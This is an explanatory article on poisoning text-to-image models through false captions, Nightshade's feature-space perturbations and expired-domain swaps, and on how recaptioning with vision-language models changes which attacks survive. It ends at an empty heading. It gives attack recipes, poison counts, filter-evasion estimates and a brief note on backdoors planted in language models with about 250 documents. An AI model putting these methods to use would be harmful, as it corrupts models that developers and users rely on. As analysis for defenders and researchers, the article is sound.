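# Synthetic captions, curated data and the poisoning of text-to-image models

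## What is caption-based poisoning, and why did it work on web captions?

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E or Midjourney, produces a picture from a written request called a prompt. Developers train such a model on a very large collection of captioned images, and for the early models they took both images and captions from the public web. Anyone can publish an image online and attach any text to it, so outsiders had some influence over what these models learned.

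Data poisoning means planting examples in a training set to change how the finished model behaves. In caption-based poisoning, the attacker mismatches images and captions so that the model learns to associate the name of one thing with the appearance of another. The target is usually a single concept, meaning a word or short phrase in a prompt, such as "dog" or "cubism". For example, an attacker might want the prompt "a dog running in snow" to produce a cat. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) proposed poisoning as a deterrent that artists and film studios could use against companies that scrape their work and ignore opt-out requests.

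### How a model learns what a word looks like

Most image generators of the period were latent diffusion models, a design described by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Training runs through the image-caption pairs and does the same thing with each. An encoder compresses the image into a smaller array of numbers, z. The training program mixes random noise ε into z, more or less of it depending on a randomly chosen step t, and the result is z_t. A text encoder turns the caption y into a set of vectors, τ(y). The model receives the noisy array, the step number and the caption vectors, and has to predict the noise. Training then adjusts the model's weights to shrink the squared error:

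L = E [ ‖ ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y)) ‖² ]

Here ε_θ is the model's prediction and E is the average over images, captions, steps and noise. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, using the user's prompt in place of the caption.

The model takes in the caption through cross-attention, which compares each region of the image with each word and passes on information from the words that fit. Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, describe it as the part of the model that aligns text with visual features. In the models they studied, the image and text encoders stay fixed during training, so the image-caption pairs largely affect cross-attention.

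The formula doesn't measure whether a caption is true. If the image shows a cat and the caption mentions a dog, the error falls when the word "dog" pushes the prediction towards a cat. After enough such examples, the model learns to associate the word with a cat's appearance. Shan and colleagues saw this kind of change inside a copy of Stable Diffusion 2 after training it on 200 poisoned images that linked "hat" to bananas. The image region that responded most to the word "hat" had the outline of a hat in the clean model and of a banana in the poisoned one.

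### Where the captions came from

Alt text is text that a web page's author attaches to an image in the page's code. Most visitors never see it, because browsers show it only when the image fails to load. Screen readers speak it aloud for blind visitors, and search engines use it to index the page.

In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) turned this text into training captions. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for images with alt text, downloaded them, and dropped any with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data. They then gave each pair an alignment score, which measures how well a caption fits an image. To compute it, they used CLIP, an OpenAI model that maps images and texts into a common space, and measured how close the two lay. They removed English pairs that scored below 0.28. This step removed about 90% of some 50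 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English. The developers of Stable Diffusion trained it on subsets of this dataset.

Even after filtering, the captions were rough. When Schuhmann and colleagues searched their dataset for a dog rolling in the snow at sunset, the first result was captioned "sun snow dog". *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of CLIP filtering, points out that many site owners write alt text to climb the search rankings and care little about describing the picture. The accessibility group WebAIM (2025) surveyed the home pages of a million leading websites and found that 18.5% of images had no alt text. Of the images that had some, 13.4% had questionable or repetitive text, such as a file name or the word "image".

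Developers tolerate inaccurate web captions because large models cope well with random errors in their labels. Models cope far worse with deliberate errors, and Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, stress that even tiny amounts can cause targeted mistakes. Accidental errors differ from one another. One photo of a dog may be captioned with a file name and another with a shop's slogan, so their effects on the model largely cancel out. An attacker's captions all repeat the same falsehood, so their effects accumulate. Shan and colleagues add that genuine examples also interfere with one another, because real photographs of dogs vary so much in composition and their captions in wording.

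### Three kinds of attack

The simplest attack is the mismatched-caption poison, an ordinary image with a false caption. For example, an attacker uploads photographs of cats with alt text about dogs. This takes no special software or knowledge of the targeted model. Research papers call it "dirty-label" poisoning.

A feature-space poison has a true caption. The attacker takes a real photograph of a dog, captions it as a dog, and changes its pixels slightly, so that a person still sees a dog but the generator's image encoder produces features close to a cat's. The model then learns to associate the word "dog" with a cat's features. Nightshade, a tool built by Shan and colleagues, makes such images, which papers call "clean-label". The attacker needs access to the generator's image encoder or a similar one.

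Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, studied an attack on vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and write text. A developer can use a VLM as a captioner, to write the captions for training images. In a miscaptioning attack, which Wu and colleagues call "adversarial mislabeling", the attacker might post a photograph of a cat with small alterations that cause the captioner to describe a dog. The developer's own system then supplies the false caption, and the pair that enters the training set resembles a mismatched-caption poison.

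### Why a small number of images can matter

A dataset of hundreds of millions of pairs looks too big for one person to disturb. But an attacker who cares only about "dog" has to compete with the dog pictures alone, and these are a small part of the whole. Shan and colleagues counted words in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION-5B chosen for attractive images. "Dog" occurred in about 0.1% of them and "fantasy" in 0.04%, and more than 92% of the nouns each occurred in less than 0.04%. Related words such as "puppy" help to teach the model what a dog looks like, so they also counted each noun together with its neighbours in meaning. Over 92% of nouns still accounted for less than 0.2% of the data each. They call this concept sparsity. (They put the dataset at 600 million pairs, while Schuhmann and colleagues give 120 million for a subset of the same name, so the percentages are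 a safer guide than absolute counts.)

### The mismatched-caption experiments

Before they built Nightshade, Shan and colleagues tested how well false captions alone could poison a text-to-image model. For each target concept they picked an unrelated destination concept, collected captions that named the target but not the destination, and paired them with images that showed the destination but not the target. They attacked 121 concepts, of which 91 were everyday objects and 30 were art styles.

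They tried this in two settings. In the first, they trained a latent diffusion model from scratch on one million pairs from Conceptual Captions, a dataset of cleaned-up alt text. Training each model took eight days on one high-end graphics processor. In the second, they took three already trained models (Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd) and continued training them on 100,000 new pairs from LAION (the appendix says 50,000) plus the poison. Companies often update models this way because training from scratch is so expensive.

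To score an attack, the researchers prompted the poisoned model for the target concept and used a CLIP-based classifier to identify what each image showed. The poisoning success rate is the share of images that fail to show the prompted concept. If the prompt is "dog", the attack succeeds whether the model produces a cat or a shapeless blur. Clean models failed less than 8% of the time. The researchers also asked 185 people to rate how well images matched their prompts.

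| Training | Clean images per concept (average) | Poisons per concept | Success rate, classifier | Success rate, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, 1 million pairs | 2,260 | 500 | 77% | 82% |
| From scratch, 1 million pairs | 2,260 | 1,000 | 92% | 98% |
| Update of a finished model, 100,000 pairs | 986,000, seen in earlier training | 750 | 85% | 85% |
| Update of a finished model, 100,000 pairs | 986,000, seen in earlier training | 1,000 | over 90% | over 90% |

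The dog-to-cat attack on Stable Diffusion XL had a weak effect with 500 poison samples and a clear effect with 1,000. Styles were easier to corrupt than objects, probably because a style fills the whole picture while an object occupies one part of it. In a separate comparison of 15 objects, the rarer ones were easier to corrupt.

These results are strong, but they came from high concentrations of poison within the targeted concept. In the model trained from scratch, 1,000 poisoned images made up only 0.1% of the training set but nearly a third of the images for the concept. The updated models had seen far more clean images, but only in earlier training. If "dog" also appears in 0.1% of the new pairs, an update of 100,000 pairs contains about 100 accurate captions with the word and 1,000 false ones. The experiments therefore show that a concentrated dose can override what a model learned earlier,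 but Shan and colleagues did not test whether 1,000 images would spoil "dog" in a model trained from scratch on hundreds of millions of pairs. By crude extrapolation from the ratio in their from-scratch test, poisoning a concept with 986,000 clean images would take more than 400,000 mismatched pairs.

Wu and colleagues later ran the same kind of attack as a baseline for their own. With 125 mismatched pairs for each of 25 concepts, it succeeded 85% of the time on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 93% on Stable Diffusion XL and 100% on FLUX, a newer model with a different architecture, so the attack evidently carries over to newer designs. A clean Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed about 9% of the time. The poisoned pairs made up a quarter of the 12,500 pairs in the fine-tuning set, so these results don't show that the attack works when poison is a small share of the data.

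Researchers have not settled whether poisoning depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data. In language models it seems to depend on the number. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For image generators the evidence points towards the share. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained one text-to-image model on datasets with different amounts of unsafe imagery. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe outputs in a set of 8 million and 26.2% in a set of 1 million. When the share was held at 1.2%, the two sizes gave nearly equal results. They studied violent or sexual content rather than false captions, but Shan and colleagues saw something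 similar with their optimised images, where the number needed rose in step with the number of clean images of the concept. A likely reason for the difference is that an attacker can invent a trigger phrase that occurs nowhere else, whereas false examples of "dog" must compete with many honest ones.

### What the attack requires

In all these experiments the researchers put the poison straight into the training set. A real attacker must first get a developer to collect it. Someone who posts mislabelled cats cannot know which sites a developer will crawl or when, and Shan and colleagues expected most poison released online to go uncollected. Carlini and colleagues found a more dependable route through expired domains. Datasets such as LAION-400M are lists of web addresses with fixed captions, and each user downloads the images anew. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve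 different pictures from the old addresses. The buyer cannot edit the captions but can put pictures of cats at addresses whose captions mention dogs. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or some 40,000 images, for $60. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of this kind. They recommended that datasets include cryptographic fingerprints of the original images so that users can detect a swap, and the check was adopted for six of the ten datasets they examined.

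The poison must also get past the filters. An alignment score should catch a photograph of a cat with a caption about a dog, and it mostly does. In a test by Shan and colleagues, such a filter caught 89% of mismatched-caption poisons while also discarding 10% of clean pairs. At that rate, an attacker who needs 1,000 poisons in the training set would need about 9,000 to be collected. This weakness was one of the reasons Shan and colleagues designed Nightshade.

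Finally, the false caption has to stay with the image until training. It did when developers used alt text as they found it. A developer who uses a captioner to write a new caption for every image discards the attacker's caption. The cat image then gets a caption about a cat, as Wu and colleagues point out, and becomes an ordinary training example.

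## How do developers caption training images today?

Most developers who document their training data now use a VLM to write the captions, which is called recaptioning. They adopted it because it makes generators follow prompts more closely. As a side effect, it also protects against false alt text, but how much depends on what the developer does with the original web text. Some discard it, some mix it with the new captions, and some may give it to the captioner as a hint.

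### Why developers replaced web captions

Alt text makes a poor training caption partly because it is written for a different purpose. Under web accessibility guidelines, it should convey what an image is for, which may not require describing the image. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (Segalis, Valevski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a portrait whose alt text names the sitter and photographer but omits the clothes, pose and background. Training on such text gives a generator few examples that connect ordinary descriptive words with the visual features they describe.

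Segalis and colleagues at Google tested whether better captions would produce a better generator. They asked people to write a short and a longer caption for each of 100 images, and used these to adapt PaLI, a Google captioning model. The adapted model then wrote new captions for 10 million photographs from LAION. The researchers continued training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on those photographs, with the new captions in place of the alt text. For comparison, they gave a second copy the same amount of extra training on the same photographs with the original alt text.

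Human raters then judged whether each generated image fully followed its prompt. The prompts came from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions, and DrawBench, a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

| Model | Images that followed the prompt, MS-COCO | Images that followed the prompt, DrawBench |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 29.3% | 15.6% |
| With extra training on alt text | 33.4% | 13.2% |
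| With extra training on new captions | 48.1% | 22.1% |

Extra training on alt text helped a little with everyday prompts and not at all with difficult ones, so the new captions account for most of the gain. In automated tests, the recaptioned model also became better at drawing the right number of objects in the right places, while the comparison model did not. But more than half of the recaptioned model's images for everyday prompts still missed something.

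Segalis and colleagues offer two explanations. The new captions resemble the prompts people type, so the model trains on the kind of text it will later receive. The new captions also contain more information about each image. On a scale from 1 to 5 for accuracy and completeness, raters gave the alt text an average of 2.9, the short new captions 3.6 and the long ones 4.3.

OpenAI made the same change at about the same time. Wu and colleagues identify its report on DALL-E 3, *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (2023), as the first to state that captions from a VLM significantly improved a text-to-image model. OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 on 95% synthetic captions and 5% original ones. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 0.67 for DALL-E 3 and 0.43 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether an image contains the objects, colours, numbers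 and positions in the prompt. But the two models differ in many ways besides their captions, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of recaptioning.

Stability AI kept far more of the web text for Stable Diffusion 3. Esser and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* that they used half original captions and half synthetic ones from CogVLM, a publicly available VLM. They also trained two otherwise similar models to isolate the effect of the captions. The model trained on the mixture scored about 50% on GenEval, compared with 43% for the model trained only on original captions.

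These companies did not release their recaptioned data. In *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2024) set out to give other researchers a public equivalent. They built a captioner from LLaVA, an open VLM design, and Meta's LLaMA-3 language model, and ran it on the roughly 1.3 billion images of DataComp-1B, a filtered web dataset. The new captions were about five times as long as the originals on average. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, rated a sample for fluency and accuracy, giving the original captions an average of 3.71 out of 5 and the new ones 4.14. Image generators trained on the new captions followed instructions better, especially complex ones.

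### How common the practice became

By 2025, recaptioning was standard among developers who disclosed their methods. Wu and colleagues read the papers and official documentation for 13 popular text-to-image models, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Nvidia's SANA. They found no concrete information about training data or captions for SDXL, Lumina-T2X or FLUX. The documentation for nine of the other ten explicitly mentioned images from the internet.

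Two of the ten documented models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, came out before DALL-E 3. The other eight all used captions from a VLM. OpenAI and Google used their own VLMs, while the developers of the other six used public ones. Any attacker can download a public captioner and test altered images on it before posting them.

Developers choose public captioners, and often small ones, partly to save money and computing time. Other researchers had used GPT-4V to caption a much smaller dataset, but Li and colleagues considered it impractical for billions of images because the fees would rise more than 10,000-fold. Even small models need considerable computing time. Aubin and colleagues used about 175,000 GPU hours to build their dataset of 104 million images, and 79% of that time went on recaptioning. They had compared several captioners on 100 images, weighing the detail and quality of the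 captions against the time taken to write them. From the InternVL3 family, they kept the 8-billion-parameter version and dropped those with 14 and 38 billion.

### Captioning in late 2025 and 2026

More recent technical reports show the same practice with newer captioners. They describe the training of image generators from Alibaba (*Z-Image*, 2025), Microsoft (*Mage-Flow*, 2026), Tencent (*WeLM-Image*, 2026), the Chinese retailer JD (Song, Li and colleagues, *JoyAI-Image*, 2026) and the research group Inclusion AI (Chen, Chen and colleagues, *LLaDA-Image*, 2026). MONET, the dataset by Aubin and colleagues, comes from Jasper Research and is free for others to use.

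| Model or dataset | Captioner | Number of captioners | Use of web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Z-Image* | Z-Captioner, Alibaba's own | 1 | Helps to remove badly matched pairs; the captioner also reads unspecified "meta information" |
| JoyAI-Image, by Song and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct; Gemini-3-Flash for a set of computer-rendered images | 2 | No role described in captioning |
| MONET, by Aubin and colleagues | Florence-2-Large, InternVL3-8B, ShareGPT4V-7B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4 | Captioners receive only the image and a short instruction |
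| *Mage-Flow* | Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 1 | No role described in captioning |
| LLaDA-Image, by Chen and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Instruct | 2 | None; captions come from the image alone |
| *WeLM-Image* | An unnamed "large VLM" | Not specified | Stored with each image; role in captions not specified |

This sample is small and leans towards developers who release their models. Three of the five generators in it depend on captioners from Alibaba's Qwen family. Wu and colleagues warn that an attack on a single VLM could affect every generator whose developer uses it for captions. But the JD, Microsoft and Inclusion AI teams chose different sizes and versions of Qwen, and an altered image that fools one model may not fool the others.

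Most of these developers also write several captions for each image. Microsoft's captioner produces four, ranging from a phrase that names the subject to a description of the lighting, viewpoint and atmosphere. JD's produces short, long and very long captions in both Chinese and English, along with a structured description of features such as the subject, background and style. Alibaba adds simulated user prompts, many of them deliberately incomplete, because real users rarely describe a whole picture. The generator trains on different versions so that it learns to handle both brief and detailed requests.

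All five generator teams include any lettering that appears in an image in its caption. Alibaba's captioner first reads the text in a picture and then writes a caption that includes it. JD uses a separate text-recognition model, passes the result to the captioner, and rejects captions that omit any of the recognised text. Including the lettering teaches the generator to draw legible writing, but it also lets someone who posts an image still get words into its caption by placing them in the picture. A good captioner should present those words as lettering, though. If a photograph of a cat has the word "dog" printed across it, the caption should describe a cat with the word "dog" over it.

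### What happens to the web text

**Some developers discard the uploader's alt text.** Segalis and colleagues did this in their 2023 experiment, and Inclusion AI does it in the captioned part of its training. Chen and colleagues also don't use alt text to write or check captions. They instruct their two captioners to describe the visible subjects, actions, spatial relations and style. One of the captioners then compares every caption with its image, including captions it wrote itself, and the pipeline removes those that mention things the image doesn't show. The JD and Microsoft pipelines probably discard alt text too, since both teams describe captions that come from the image, but neither team says outright that it discarded the web text.

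Inclusion AI also trains mostly on images without captions, which make up more than 90% of its 220 million training samples. In the image-only stages, a VLM converts part of an image into numerical features, the training program hides some of them, and the generator learns to produce that part of the image from the rest. Inclusion AI adds text only during later fine-tuning, which uses fewer than 22 million samples. A false caption could do harm only at that stage, but because the captioned set is so small, a given number of poisoned images would make up a larger share of it.

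**Others mix original and synthetic captions.** OpenAI did this for DALL-E 3, and Stability AI did it for Stable Diffusion 3. An attacker's false caption can still reach the generator, but less often than if every image kept its original caption. About one training example in 20 has its original caption with OpenAI's ratio, and one in two with Stability AI's.

**A developer can also give the captioner the information that came with the image.** The captioner uses it as a hint when writing the caption. Alibaba does this, and *Z-Image* gives the example of a magazine cover whose caption correctly identifies the lake in the background as West Lake in Hangzhou. Alibaba found that this information made its captioner much less likely to invent names for public figures, landmarks and events.

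It is unclear whether outsiders can influence these hints. Alibaba doesn't specify whether its "meta information" includes alt text, and some of its images come from large internal collections, whose records may be more reliable than a web page. Alibaba does use alt text to filter images, scoring how well each image matches its alt text and discarding pairs that score poorly. The filter might therefore remove a poisoned image with a crudely mismatched caption, rather than leave it to receive an accurate new one.

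Tencent's practice is harder to classify because *WeLM-Image* doesn't make clear whether the captioner ever reads the raw web text. Tencent keeps that text in the same record as the image, along with details of the source, so a captioner could easily use it. The paper describes captions that vary in language, length and style, and a later rewriting step that adds text found in posters and screenshots.

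### Why some developers keep it

The main reason is that web text contains names. A captioner can describe what an image shows, but it may not recognise a particular person, place, species or product. In one example from Li and colleagues, the original caption is "Western Kingbird" and the new one describes a small grey and yellow bird on a branch. The new caption is more detailed, but a generator can't learn from it what a western kingbird is. Captioners also get names wrong. In an example from Segalis and colleagues, the alt text identifies a motorcycle as a 2013 Ducati Monster, but the short synthetic caption calls it a Benelli, a different make.

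Stability AI kept half of its original captions because Esser and colleagues were concerned that synthetic captions could cause a generator to lose the ability to depict concepts that the VLM couldn't recognize.

An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests how much can be lost. They trained versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, on different mixtures of original and new captions. They then had each version classify photographs from ImageNet, a dataset whose 1,000 categories include many specific animal breeds and species, and pick the right descriptive sentence for photographs from MS-COCO.

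| Share of original captions in training | Correct ImageNet category | Correct MS-COCO sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.0% | 53.0% |
| 10% | 58.4% | 60.9% |
| 30% | 65.1% | 62.7% |
| 50% | 67.2% | 61.9% |
| 100% | 69.7% | 57.3% |

When CLIP was trained without any original captions, its accuracy on ImageNet fell by almost half. Losing specific names is a likely cause, although the original captions are also much shorter and closer in form to category labels. On the descriptive sentences, a mixture did better than either kind of caption alone. The percentages don't apply directly to image generators, because CLIP isn't one, but a generator also has to learn what names refer to.

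Restoring 10% of the original captions recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy on ImageNet. Keeping even a small share of them, such as OpenAI's 5%, therefore looks worthwhile. But doing so may also help attackers. If the captioner never uses a name, that name appears only in web text, and a few false captions could disproportionately affect what the generator learns for it. None of these studies tested this.

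OpenAI had another reason for keeping some original captions. Captioning models often repeat patterns, such as a certain length or opening phrase, and a generator trained only on their captions can become too dependent on those patterns. It may then do poorly when a user types a short or oddly worded prompt. Including a small amount of text written by people helps prevent this.

Developers can now get some of that variety without web text by varying caption length, simulating user prompts or using several captioners. Aubin and colleagues tested the last method by training five small generators on ImageNet pictures. Four each used captions from a different captioner, and the fifth used a random mixture of all four. The fifth generator's images matched their prompts best but scored worst on a standard measure of image quality. The test prompts also came from all four captioners, which favoured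 the fifth generator. The experiment therefore only modestly supports using several captioners.

Using more captioners doesn't necessarily supply missing names, however. If none of them recognises a western kingbird, none of their captions will mention one. Larger and newer VLMs should recognise more, which would weaken the case for keeping web text, but new people, products and art styles will always appear after a captioner's training ends.

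### What the leading closed models leave open

Outsiders know much less about how developers caption training images for the leading commercial generators. Microsoft's *Mage-Flow* paper describes OpenAI's GPT-Image, Google's Nano Banana and ByteDance's Seedream as having limited transparency. Chen and colleagues say the data and training recipes of proprietary systems are largely inaccessible.

According to Wu and colleagues, OpenAI captioned the training images for DALL-E 3 with its own VLM, and Google did the same for Imagen 3 in 2024. The Alibaba team cites Seedream 4.0 as a system that uses separate modules to read text in images and detect watermarks.

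These details concern older models or single steps in the process. They don't show which captioners OpenAI and Google use for their current generators, what share of the original captions the companies keep, or whether the captioner sees any web text. An attacker trying to plant a false caption in one of these systems would have to guess all three.

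## Which existing poisons survive recaptioning?

Recaptioning stops a mismatched-caption poison only if the developer also ignores the image's original web text. It does little against a feature-space poison such as Nightshade, which needs accurate captions, because the captioner supplies them. How well an attack still works depends on how each developer uses the original text and on the generator's design.

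### Mismatched captions

Suppose an attacker posts 1,000 photographs of cats with alt text about dogs. If the developer replaces all web text with synthetic captions, the photographs become ordinary training data for "cat", even if the captioner is imperfect. It may mistake a few cats for foxes or fail to mention the animal, but it won't call them all dogs.

The attack partly survives if the developer mixes original and synthetic captions. OpenAI used 5% original captions for DALL-E 3, and at that ratio about 50 of the 1,000 photographs would keep their false captions. Stable Diffusion 3 used 50%, at which about 500 would keep them. To get 1,000 false pairs into training, the attacker would need 20,000 photographs at the first ratio and 2,000 at the second.

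Recaptioning affects genuine dog pictures much less, because a captioner also labels them as dogs. In the from-scratch experiment by Shan and colleagues, 1,000 poisons made up nearly a third of the images for a concept. If 500 false captions survive, their share is 18%, and if 50 survive, it is 2%. An even mixture of original and synthetic captions would therefore leave the attacker with 500, a dose that worked in that experiment, while OpenAI's ratio would leave 50. Fifty false captions could still matter in a small fine-tuning set with few genuine dog pictures.

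A developer can choose between the two captions once for each image, or choose again every time the image comes up in training. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues) describes the second method, in which the training program picks a caption at random, with a fixed probability, whenever it samples an image. If the choice happens only once, the same 50 of the 1,000 cat photographs carry the false caption throughout training and the rest never do. If it happens each time, a new random set of about 50 carries the false caption in each pass through the data. The chance that a given photograph has appeared with its false caption at least once after n passes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which comes to about 400 of the 1,000 photographs after ten passes and 640 after twenty.

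Both methods produce about 500 false examples over ten passes. Choosing the caption afresh on each pass spreads them over more photographs, so the model is less likely to memorise a few individual examples and may learn the false association more generally. But each of those photographs also appears with an accurate caption most of the time. The difference between the methods is probably small compared with the difference between 5% and 50%.

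Developers who keep web captions can also check them. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), on Alibaba's image generator, describes a dataset of images with raw web captions, images with new captions, and images with fused captions that combine the two. Alibaba runs two alignment models over the raw captions and removes mismatched pairs. If these caught 89% of false captions, the rate Shan and colleagues measured for a similar filter, five or six of the 50 false pairs would remain, or 55 of the 500. An attacker facing both the filter and a 5% mixture would need some 180,000 photographs in the crawl to get 1,000 false pairs into the training data. A fused caption for one of the cat photographs might mention both animals, which would probably weaken the link between "dog" and the picture without removing it.

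Developers also have a reason unrelated to security for using little web text. Betker and colleagues trained generators on mixtures with 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% synthetic captions. Images matched their prompts better as the synthetic share rose, and the 65% mixture did so badly that the researchers dropped it midway. *Z-Image* reports that Alibaba likewise used the original text with only a small probability when training its generator. Alibaba included this text to teach the model about the world, and the text reaches the model separately from the information that Alibaba gives to its captioner.

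### False alt text as a hint

If the captioner reads the alt text before it writes, the arithmetic above no longer applies, because false alt text could affect every caption for that image, short or long. Whether it does should depend on how clearly the picture contradicts it. A VLM shown a sharp photograph of a cat will probably write "cat" whatever the alt text contains. It has much less evidence to go on when the alt text supplies a detail that the picture can't confirm, such as the name of a lake or a painter.

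*Institutional Books* (2026), a project on digitised books, offers some evidence. Researchers cut illustrations out of scanned pages and sent each one to an OpenAI model for captioning, along with text from the page. They worded the instructions to limit the model's reliance on that text when an illustration was ambiguous, but the model sometimes summarised the text instead of describing the picture. In one case it described a person demonstrating a soroban, a Japanese abacus, because the page text was about that. The model relied on the text most when the picture was vague or when the software had cut out the wrong part of the page.

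In that project, though, the text came from the same page as the picture and wasn't meant to mislead. The example shows that a captioner can follow the text rather than the image, even when instructed otherwise, but not how often a deliberately false hint would succeed in a training pipeline. A developer could measure this by captioning the same images with true hints, false hints and no hints.

Names are the obvious target because of what these hints are for. The information Alibaba gives its captioner can prevent invented names only if the captioner relies on it. A later Alibaba generator also uses "knowledge captions", which add background information that isn't visible in the image (*Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, 2026). If any of that information comes from web pages, outsiders can write some of it.

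The *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes an additional check that Tencent runs on names in captions. A separate program identifies named entities and passes them to the captioner, and the pipeline then compares the finished caption with the program's list. This should catch a caption that drops or changes a name, but not a wrong name that appears in both the list and the caption.

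A false hint is therefore a poor way to get dogs captioned as cats, but a more promising way to attach a wrong name to a picture. For example, an attacker could post ordinary fantasy paintings under the name of a particular painter. An alignment filter would have trouble catching this false attribution, since the text fits everything visible in the image.

### Split-view poisoning

Carlini and colleagues call their expired-domain attack split-view poisoning because the people who compile a dataset and the people who later download it see different images at the same address. The attacker doesn't need to guess when a developer will download the images, since every download after the attacker buys the domain gets the replacements.

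In 2022, Carlini and colleagues checked which domains in ten datasets had expired and were for sale. An attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of at least 0.02% of the images in each dataset, and 0.79% in the most exposed one. Older datasets were easier to attack because more of their domains had expired.

Captioning the images after download repairs the mismatch, because the captioner describes the file that the developer has. If a cat has replaced a dog, the caption describes a cat. But if a research group publishes synthetic captions with a list of web addresses, anyone who later downloads the images and reuses those captions faces the same risk as with alt text. Checking cryptographic fingerprints would expose the swap, but it would also reject images that a website has harmlessly resized or re-encoded.

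Recaptioning also doesn't change who controls the image. Someone who buys an expired domain that a dataset links to can serve Nightshade images from it. Most poisoned images posted online may never reach a training set, and this would solve that problem. The attacker would no longer need to control the caption, because the developer's captioner would write a suitable one.

### How Nightshade makes its images

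Shan and colleagues describe three steps for making Nightshade images, here with "dog" as the target and "cat" as the destination.

1. The attacker collects real photographs of dogs with their captions. A text encoder measures how close each caption lies to the word "dog", and the attacker picks at random from the 5,000 closest. This favours captions that are mainly about the dog. The random choice makes it harder for a defender to reproduce the same set.
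2. The attacker asks a text-to-image model for "a photo of a cat" many times. The results, called anchor images, are typical of what the model already draws for that word.
3. The attacker pairs each dog photograph with an anchor image and adjusts the photograph's pixels until its features resemble those of the anchor.

The third step is an optimisation problem. If x is the dog photograph, a the anchor image and δ the change to the pixels, the program looks for the δ that minimises

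‖ F(x + δ) − F(a) ‖² + α · max( d(δ) − p, 0 )

F is the image encoder, so the first term measures how far the altered dog is from the cat in the encoder's features. The function d is LPIPS, which estimates how visible the change is to a person. The second term is zero as long as the change stays within the perturbation budget p, which is 0.07. Beyond that, the term grows with a weight of α and pushes the change back down. The program adjusted each image 500 times, which took about 94 seconds per image on a consumer graphics card.

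Much of the attack's strength comes from the anchor images. The anchors are all plain, typical cats and vary less than photographs from the web, so the poisoned images push the model in nearly the same direction. Shan and colleagues needed about 800 images for a successful attack when they used the perturbation method from Glaze, an earlier tool that protects artists' styles from imitation. Nightshade succeeded 70–80% of the time with 50 images and over 84% of the time with 200.

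In the models trained from scratch, Nightshade needed on average 2% as many poison images as there were clean images related to the concept. At that rate, a concept with 986,000 clean images would take about 20,000 poisons, compared with the earlier estimate of more than 400,000 for mismatched captions. Both extrapolations are equally crude, but the difference suggests how much Nightshade's optimisation reduces the number of poisons needed.

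### The recaptioning test

The altered photograph still shows what any person would call a dog, so an accurate new caption contains "dog", the word the attack depends on. Recaptioning would make the image harmless only if the captioner wrote "cat" instead.

Shan and colleagues tested this defence. They prepared 300 Nightshade images for each concept, then replaced the captions of all images in the training set, poisoned and clean, with new ones written by a captioner called BLIP. They trained a model from scratch on the recaptioned images and also used them to update Stable Diffusion XL. The attack's success rate fell by less than 6% in both cases. BLIP's captions often contained the poisoned concept or a related one.

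They explain this by what the two encoders were trained to do. Many captioners use image encoders trained to match pictures with text, which respond mostly to the overall content. A generator's encoder is trained to reconstruct pictures and may be more sensitive to fine detail, where Nightshade makes its changes. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) similarly describes Nightshade images as still recognisable to standard classifiers. An alignment filter gave further evidence, catching 47% of Nightshade images compared with 89% of mismatched-caption poisons.

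The test doesn't show how often BLIP wrote the right word, because it used 300 poisoned images when about 100 were usually enough. If BLIP had left the dog out of half the captions, 150 usable poisons would have remained. Success could therefore fall only slightly even if a fairly large number of captions were unsuitable. An attacker with only 60 images in the training set would have a smaller margin for captioning errors.

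BLIP is also several generations old. Wu and colleagues (2025) describe Nightshade as immune to VLM captioners, but they rely on the earlier test, not a new one. Newer captioners could change the result in either direction. They should recognise ordinary objects more reliably, which helps the attacker, but they also produce much longer captions. A paragraph about the dog, the sofa, the curtains and the afternoon light ties the altered features to many words. Nightshade's first step selects captions that concentrate on the target, and recaptioning replaces those captions. Developers who train on several captions per image would restore some of that concentration, because the shortest caption often does little more than name the subject.

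A poison can work even if the captioner doesn't use the exact target word. Shan and colleagues found that poisoning "dog" also damaged "puppy" and "husky", an effect they call bleed-through. With 100 poisons in Stable Diffusion XL, the success rate was 85% for the targeted concepts, 76% for their closest neighbours in meaning and 69% for the next closest. It fell to 22% for more distant concepts and 5% for unrelated ones. They tested the related words in prompts rather than in training captions, but captions probably work similarly, so a poisoned image recaptioned as "a husky" should still contribute to an attack on "dog".

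### Does Nightshade work on other models?

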